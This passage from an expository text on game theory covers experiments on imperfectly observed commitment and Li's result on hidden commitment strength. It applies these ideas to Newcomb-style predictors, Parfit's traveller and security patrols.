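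| Session | Leaders | Expanded in the first round | Expanded in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise, 5 rounds | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% noise, 5 rounds | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10% noise, 5 rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10% noise, 10 rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

With 10% noise, most leaders began by holding, as Bagwell's argument predicts, but moved away from this with experience. With 1% noise, nearly all leaders expanded by the end, more often than leaders whose moves were perfectly visible, perhaps because the students playing without noise got bored. The version published in 2000, which covered four variants of the game, also found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

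The followers' behaviour explains why. In the noisy sessions, they treated a report of expansion as true. They held after only 16 of 212 such reports (7.5%), while followers with perfect information held after about 10% of expansions. If followers always do this, a leader facing 10% noise averages 4.48 marks by expanding and 3.52 by holding, so it soon learns to expand.

Huck and Müller see some support for the mixed equilibrium of Van Damme and Hurkens, and the leaders' final choices are consistent with it. But late in the sessions there were few reports of holding, so the data can hardly distinguish followers who randomise after such reports from followers who believe every report. Müller, in *The quality of the signal matters*, tested whether leaders did well just because everyone knew they had moved first, and attributes the results to the quality of the reports instead.

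### When nobody knows how strong the commitment is

An observer may know that a commitment exists but not how strongly it binds. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies this with a borrower who offers an interest rate r to an investor. The investor then lends an amount i, which is worth 2i to the borrower. If the borrower doesn't repay the loan with interest, a court takes its property, worth θ, and gives it to the investor. The court is a third party, and θ is the size of its penalty. The borrower's payoffs are

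i − ri if it repays,

2i − θ if it defaults.

The borrower repays a loan of i at interest rate r if i(1 + r) is no more than θ. Lending costs the investor i + i²/2, so an investor who is sure of repayment lends i = r. The borrower would ideally offer a rate of 0.5 and earn 0.25, but investors will fully trust that offer only if they know that θ is at least 0.75. If investors know that θ is 0.1, the highest rate the borrower can credibly offer is about 0.092, which earns it 0.083.

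Now suppose only the borrower knows θ. Of all borrowers, 80% are strong, with θ at 0.75 or more, and 20% are weak, with θ at 0.1. Strong borrowers can't separate themselves by offering 0.5, because weak ones would make the same offer and default. But both types could offer 0.5. The investor allows for defaults and lends 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Strong borrowers repay and earn 0.1, while weak ones default and earn 0.3. Both types earn more than 0.083, and the investor earns more than it would by lending to everyone at the weak borrower's rate.

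This arrangement is an equilibrium if the investor takes any unexpected offer as a sign of weakness. Li rules out that belief with the Intuitive Criterion, a standard restriction on beliefs that Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. Under this criterion, if one type would lose by making an unexpected offer no matter what the observer concluded, and another type could gain by making it, the observer may not attribute the offer to the first type.

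Suppose a borrower offers 0.19. The investor would lend at most 0.19, so a weak borrower would earn at most 0.28 by defaulting, less than its present 0.3. A strong borrower would earn 0.154 if the investor believed it was strong, more than its present 0.1. The investor must therefore conclude that the borrower is strong, so strong borrowers switch to the lower rate and the present arrangement ends. Strong borrowers can't settle at 0.19 either, because weak borrowers, now identifiable and earning only 0.083, would copy the offer and default for 0.28.

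Li proves that under this criterion every borrower offers 0.092 and earns 0.083, even if nearly all are strong. The general theorem covers many other contracts in which the types differ only in how much they would lose by breaking their word. Public information about borrowers then helps only if it improves the worst case. If a rating agency could certify that every borrower in a group had property worth at least 0.3, each could offer about 0.24 and earn 0.183, however much more some of them had.

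The result depends heavily on the belief restriction. The investor infers strength from the offer of 0.19 because weak borrowers are earning 0.3, but weak borrowers stop earning 0.3 as soon as strong borrowers act on that inference. An investor who foresaw this might reasonably refuse to draw the inference. Li calls the restriction mild, and it is among the weakest in common use, yet it selects the outcome that every type of borrower likes least. Li also notes that in studies of long-term relationships, by contrast, private information about commitment does affect the contracts people make.

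### A predictor that reads and a predictor that reasons

Bagwell's follower infers the leader's action from the equilibrium rather than from examining this particular leader, so its belief stays the same if the leader secretly does something else. A predictor that reads an agent's disposition would change its forecast if that disposition changed, so Bagwell's argument doesn't apply to it. But the argument may apply to a predictor that works out what a sensible agent would do and checks its conclusion against an imperfect sensor.

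Suppose a two-boxer can have the transparent box locked before the forecast, and the predictor has a sensor that detects locks with 99% accuracy. If the predictor always goes by the sensor, locking raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, for an expected net gain of $979,000. The agent's payoffs have the same ranking as those of Bagwell's leader, with locking in place of expanding and a full box in place of cutting back. So if the predictor reasons like Bagwell's follower, the only equilibrium without randomising has no lock and an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000. Another equilibrium, with the same sensor, has the agent lock the box 99% of the time and average about $999,990. There the predictor is so confident of a lock that it fills the box in 99.9% of cases even when the sensor detects none. Its responsiveness is exactly 0.001, meaning that locking raises the chance of a full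 box by just enough to cover the $1,000 that the lock costs.

As in the game with stubborn leaders, other people's locks can make the predictor trust its sensor. If more than 1% of agents have relatives who lock the box regardless, and more than 1% can't get a lock at all, the forecast will always follow the sensor's reading. The remaining agents then gain $979,000 from a lock. The relatives' own reasons for acting matter because a helper who wants the agent to have as much money as possible has the same incentives as the agent, so a predictor that reasons about one can reason about the other. An employer who locks every transparent box to satisfy an insurer is more like Katz's owner who pays a commission, and a predictor that knows about the insurer can expect a lock without seeing it.

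A predictor that sometimes sees nothing causes much less trouble than one that sometimes sees the wrong thing. Suppose it sees whether there is a lock with probability v, and otherwise knows that it failed to look. If it expects no lock when it can't look, fitting one is worth $(1,000,000v − 1,000), as it was for the helper whom the predictor might not notice. If it expects a lock, leaving the lock off gains $1,000 but loses $1,000,000 with probability v. The agent therefore fits the lock in both cases if v is above 0.001, and a predictor that understands this will fill the box even when it hasn't looked. At v = 0.01, being able to fit a lock is then worth $999,000, compared with $9,000 if a predictor that can't look assumes the agent will do what it would do alone.

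When instructions are secret, the predictor may also doubt that the agent has committed at all. Suppose the predictor sees the agent hire a locksmith but can't tell whether the locksmith fitted a lock. Whatever the predictor concludes, the agent is $1,000 better off if the locksmith does nothing. A predictor that reasons about the agent's incentives therefore expects no lock, although forward induction might suggest that nobody pays a locksmith for nothing. The hidden contract worked in the $6 game because a tough delegate costs no more than a weak one when the proposer makes the high offer. A lawyer with secret orders to refuse blackmail is in the same position, since a blackmailer who believes in the orders never makes the demand. Parfit's traveller is more like the agent with the locksmith, because a rescued traveller does have to pay.

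The traveller's case also shows a limit of Li's result. Suppose the driver's trip costs $500, and each traveller has left a pledge with a friend, who keeps it if the traveller doesn't pay. The pledge is $1,000 for 80% of travellers and $100 for the rest, and the driver can't tell which. If everyone promises $625, the driver expects $500 and makes the trip. A traveller with a large pledge might promise $510 instead, hoping to look trustworthy. But a traveller with a small pledge would get home and forfeit $100 under either promise, so the Intuitive Criterion doesn't let the driver rule that traveller out. The arrangement survives, whereas treating everyone as the weakest type would leave them all in the desert. Li's weak borrowers lose by copying a cheaper offer because the investor lends them a little less, and the driver can't rescue anyone a little less. (A stricter restriction on the driver's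 beliefs could still break the arrangement.)

In Newcomb's problem, the agent makes no offer for the predictor to interpret. If the predictor knows that 80% of agents face a fine large enough to stop them taking both boxes, it can fill boxes according to that share. Agents whose fines are hidden therefore aren't all treated as if they had the weakest commitment, although an agent with a large fine still gains from proving it.

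A predictor may also have a long record to go by. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, notes that models of security patrols usually treat the defender as committed because an attacker can watch many patrols and learn how often the defender uses each route. Such a record is evidence about the policy, so a defender who changes the policy will eventually change the attacker's expectations. Conitzer asks what happens when the attacker can observe some aspects of the defender's actions but not others. An attacker might learn how often a guard stands at the gate, for example, but not whether the guard's radio works. The defender can then gain from a reputation for guarding the gate, but has to decide whether to repair the radio knowing that the decision won't affect what the attacker expects.
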